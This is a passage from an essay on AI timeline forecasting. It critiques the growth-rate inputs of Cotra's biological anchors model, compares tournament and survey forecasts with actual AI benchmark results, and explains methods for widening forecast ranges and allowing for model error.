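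Yudkowsky had argued from the start that the anchors had no real connection to the compute AI would need. One reason to doubt them is that nearly all the computation in the evolution anchor takes place in tiny worms called nematodes. Astral Codex Ten replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the result. That is true of the median, but it doesn't show that the median is right. The spread also matters, because the short and long horizons are five orders of magnitude apart, which makes a difference of 13 years at Cotra's growth rate and 5 years at the measured one.

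Yudkowsky also expected the field to move to new methods that nobody could express as better algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such shift has happened. The closest thing is the switch in 2024 to models that use more computation on each question, which Cotra's framework doesn't count. Critics of Cotra's report see this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

Nobody has built transformative AI, so the argument can't be settled yet. Agreement between the corrected model and today's forecasts is weak evidence, since many forecasters use the same measurements from Epoch AI. At the measured rate, effective compute would grow by about seven orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2027. If transformative AI arrived in 2027, the middle anchors would have been nearly five orders of magnitude too high, an error that the faster growth in supply would not explain. If it arrived around 2032,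 the anchors would look about right.

Readers could trace the error to Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress because she had published every input separately instead of guessing 2050 directly.

### Single values for the growth rates

Cotra gave the requirement a very wide distribution but used single numbers for the growth rates. Hobbhahn warned that this left uncertainty about the growth rates out of the result, and said they should be distributions that change over time. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

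Suppose Cotra had given a 75% chance to her own growth rates and a 25% chance to growth of 10.7-fold a year. Her published model gave about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, and the faster growth would have raised that to nearly 50%. Weighting the two gives about 20%, twice the published figure. The forecast would still have been centred on the wrong decade, but readers would have taken 2031 more seriously. It would also have shown that the rate of algorithmic progress, on which Cotra had spent the least time, was one of the inputs that mattered most.

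### Newer estimates of the same inputs

Estimates of algorithmic progress have kept rising. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year, twice the rate in Astral Codex Ten's comparison. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would grow 22-fold a year and take nine years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. The older estimates come from different measurements and don't all describe the same quantity. Still, the best available estimate at any time since 2020 would have been too low, judged by the next one.

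Physical compute may have grown more slowly than outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If training compute grew from 10²³ operations in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2026, it grew 3.2-fold a year, though other companies may have trained larger models.

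The effect on a forecast depends on whether the overestimates have grown. If outsiders' estimates have always been twice the true value, their growth rate is right. But if the estimates were right three years ago and are now three times the true value, apparent growth of 3.6-fold a year would really be 2.5-fold. The sixfold gain from algorithms, which researchers estimate as a residual, would then be almost ninefold. Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains is consistent with this second case.

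### A tournament's forecasts of the same inputs

One person's forecast can be wrong through bad luck, so it helps to look at groups. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts on various risks and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts. Some of its questions closely matched the inputs to Cotra's model, and Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the answers into that model. The last column here is based on Epoch AI's figures for recent growth rates and its 2023 cost estimate.

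| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $60 million in 2023 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2 years, after 2025 | 8.4 years | 0.6 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.4 years |

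Cotra and the superforecasters both underestimated all three growth rates. The superforecasters' rates multiply to 2.0-fold a year, which would take 40 years to cross twelve orders of magnitude. In Cotra's model, which has ceilings, their rates gave a median date of about 2090. Hadshar combined the fast end of the superforecasters' 90% range for every input, and the median was still 2065. Combining the slow ends gave a date after 2100. Some of the growth forecasts run to 2050, so a slowdown could still make them look better.

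Part of the error came from a shared source. Hadshar quotes one team's notes on the computation price question, according to which five of eight forecasters had relied on faulty data. Many had used an outdated Wikipedia article, so they predicted prices that chipmakers had already beaten. On spending, many forecasters started from the cost of current models and applied a modest multiplier.

The superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithms, but their question concerned image classifiers and the same AlexNet test that had misled her. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives the superforecasters' 90% range as 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold a year, the experts' as 1.4-fold to 1.7-fold, and Epoch AI's 80% range at the time as 1.6-fold to 4.5-fold. A threefold gain falls inside only Epoch AI's range, and a sixfold gain is above all three.

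The participants' own views also conflicted. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters themselves gave 3.75%, defining it as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. They may have rejected the model, but that can't explain the experts' inconsistency. The experts gave a 16% chance of such growth by 2070 and a 10% chance by 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

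### Scored questions

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants gave to what AI achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
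| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but this assumes the four results were independent. Rapid improvement in language models was behind all of them, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. Without assuming independence, the chance of all four could be anything up to 2.3%.

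The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected machines to capture 32 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost about half what it actually cost. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the questions as a whole. The typical member of each group did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even the group median did not. Combining people's forecasts reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share.

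Newer panels have forecast AI test results more accurately, but they still tend to underestimate how fast AI will progress. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals with short timelines, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
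|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

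The revenue forecast multiplied a starting figure by a growth rate. The survey's starting figure was $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, so the start was too low by a factor of 1.36. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, but revenue grew 4.75-fold, so the growth rate was too low by a factor of 1.4. Neither error was large, but together they made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.9.

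In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Counted in doublings, that was nearly nine-tenths of the growth the experts expected by December.

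Cotra finished third in the 2025 survey and knew well how the biological anchors forecast had missed. She published new forecasts for 2026 in mid-January, and within weeks she thought the ones about software engineering were much too conservative. She revisited the other forecasts five months early in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), after AI systems had proved dozens of little-known theorems. She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, but now found that prediction harder to judge than she had first thought.

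Most of these errors underestimated progress, but forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and public concern about AI, and the AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. The errors give some reason to forecast faster progress, but nearly all of them come from the same few years and reflect the same event, an unexpectedly fast run of progress after 2020. A forecaster who counts them as a dozen independent lessons will be too confident that the next error will lean the same way. It is safer to shift the middle of the forecast somewhat and widen its range a lot.

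### Widening a range by past errors

The physicist Alexander Shlyakhter worked out a way of doing this from records instead of by feel. Shlyakhter, in *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors for Current Models*, collected old estimates whose true values were later known and measured how far each had missed, in units of its own stated uncertainty. For a projection with a low, a middle and a high value, he treated half the distance from low to high as one standard deviation. So

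x = (true value − middle value) ÷ (half the distance from low to high)

If a country's projected population was 10 million, with a range of 9 to 11 million, and the true figure was 13 million, x is 3. For lopsided ranges, he measured the two sides separately. If the stated ranges are accurate and errors follow a bell curve, x should be above 3 or below -3 in only 0.27% of cases.

He found many more large misses than that in measurements from nuclear physics, measurements of uranium in soil, the United Nations' 1972 population projections for 1985, and the US government's energy projections for 1990. The energy projections made in 1987 were more accurate than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so they were just as overconfident. Projections for broad sectors of the economy were no less overconfident than those for narrow ones.

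To describe the pattern, Shlyakhter supposed that forecasters understate their standard deviation by a random amount, whose typical size he called u. If u is 0, errors follow the bell curve. If u is 1 or more, the chance of a large miss falls much more slowly, and for x of 3 or more it is roughly

chance of missing by more than x = e^(−x ÷ (0.7u + 0.6))

Physical measurements had a u of about 1, which gives a 10% chance of missing by more than three stated standard deviations. Population and energy projections had a u of about 3, which raises that chance to 33%.

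These figures give a rule for widening a forecast's range. On a bell curve, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way. With a u of 1 it has to extend about 3 standard deviations, so the range should be nearly twice as wide. With a u of 3 it has to extend about 6.2, so the range should be nearly four times as wide. For a multiplied forecast, the widening applies on the logarithmic scale. The forecast for the largest training run of 2030 had a range of a factor of 9 either way if its four factors were independent. Widened as for physical measurements, that becomes a factor of about 60. Widened as for energy projections, it becomes a factor of about 4,000, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast.

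The choice of past forecasts therefore matters as much as the method, and a forecaster should use ones that resemble the new forecast. For example, a forecaster with 20 old forecasts of AI inputs can skip the formula, measure how many times wider each range would have needed to be to include the true value, and widen new ranges by the multiple that would have covered 18 of the 20. But if all 20 date from the same few years, one burst of progress may have caused most of the misses, and the multiple could be far off for the next decade.

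Shlyakhter's multiples are probably too small, because he left out the worst misses. He dropped about a quarter of the energy projections and 31 of 164 countries, some of them because unexpected migration had ruined the projection. He described the extreme errors as cases of using the wrong model. He also recommended applying the widening as a separate, clearly labelled last step, so that readers who think a particular study is better than average can undo it.

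### Allowing for a wrong model

Widening works for quantities. A small probability from a long chain of steps needs a different correction, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg set out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were thinking of calculations such as the risk that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. If physicists calculate a chance of one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand has a serious flaw, the possibility of a flaw matters far more than the billion. The formula is

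P(event) = P(model right) × P(event if right) + P(model wrong) × P(event if wrong)

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 from a list of ten steps. If there is a 20% chance that the list is seriously wrong, and the chance of AGI would be 10% in that case, the total is 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.3%, nearly six times the original. Most of the total comes from the second term, so refining the probabilities of the ten steps would change little. Halving the 0.4%, for example, would lower the total only to 2.2%.

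Both new inputs are judgements, and the answer depends on them. The 10% should come from somewhere other than the model, such as a direct guess made beforehand or other people's forecasts. It matches the lowest estimate from the judges of the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered. Using the judges' highest estimate, 45%, would raise the total to 9.3%. Shlyakhter's discarded cases are a rough guide to the chance that the model is wrong. He set aside 19% of the population projections and 26% of the energy projections, so 20% is not excessive for a forecast about something that has never happened.

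The same formula lowers probabilities that are too close to 1. If a model gives an event a 95% chance, and the event has a 50% chance if the model is wrong, the same 20% allowance for model error lowers the forecast to 86%. Brendan Halstead's cuts to the AI Futures Model's probabilities have the same effect.

The allowance for a wrong model should cover only the doubts that remain after the forecaster has corrected the chain of steps. Someone who raises the probability of each step to allow for mistakes and then adds a 20% allowance counts the same doubt twice.
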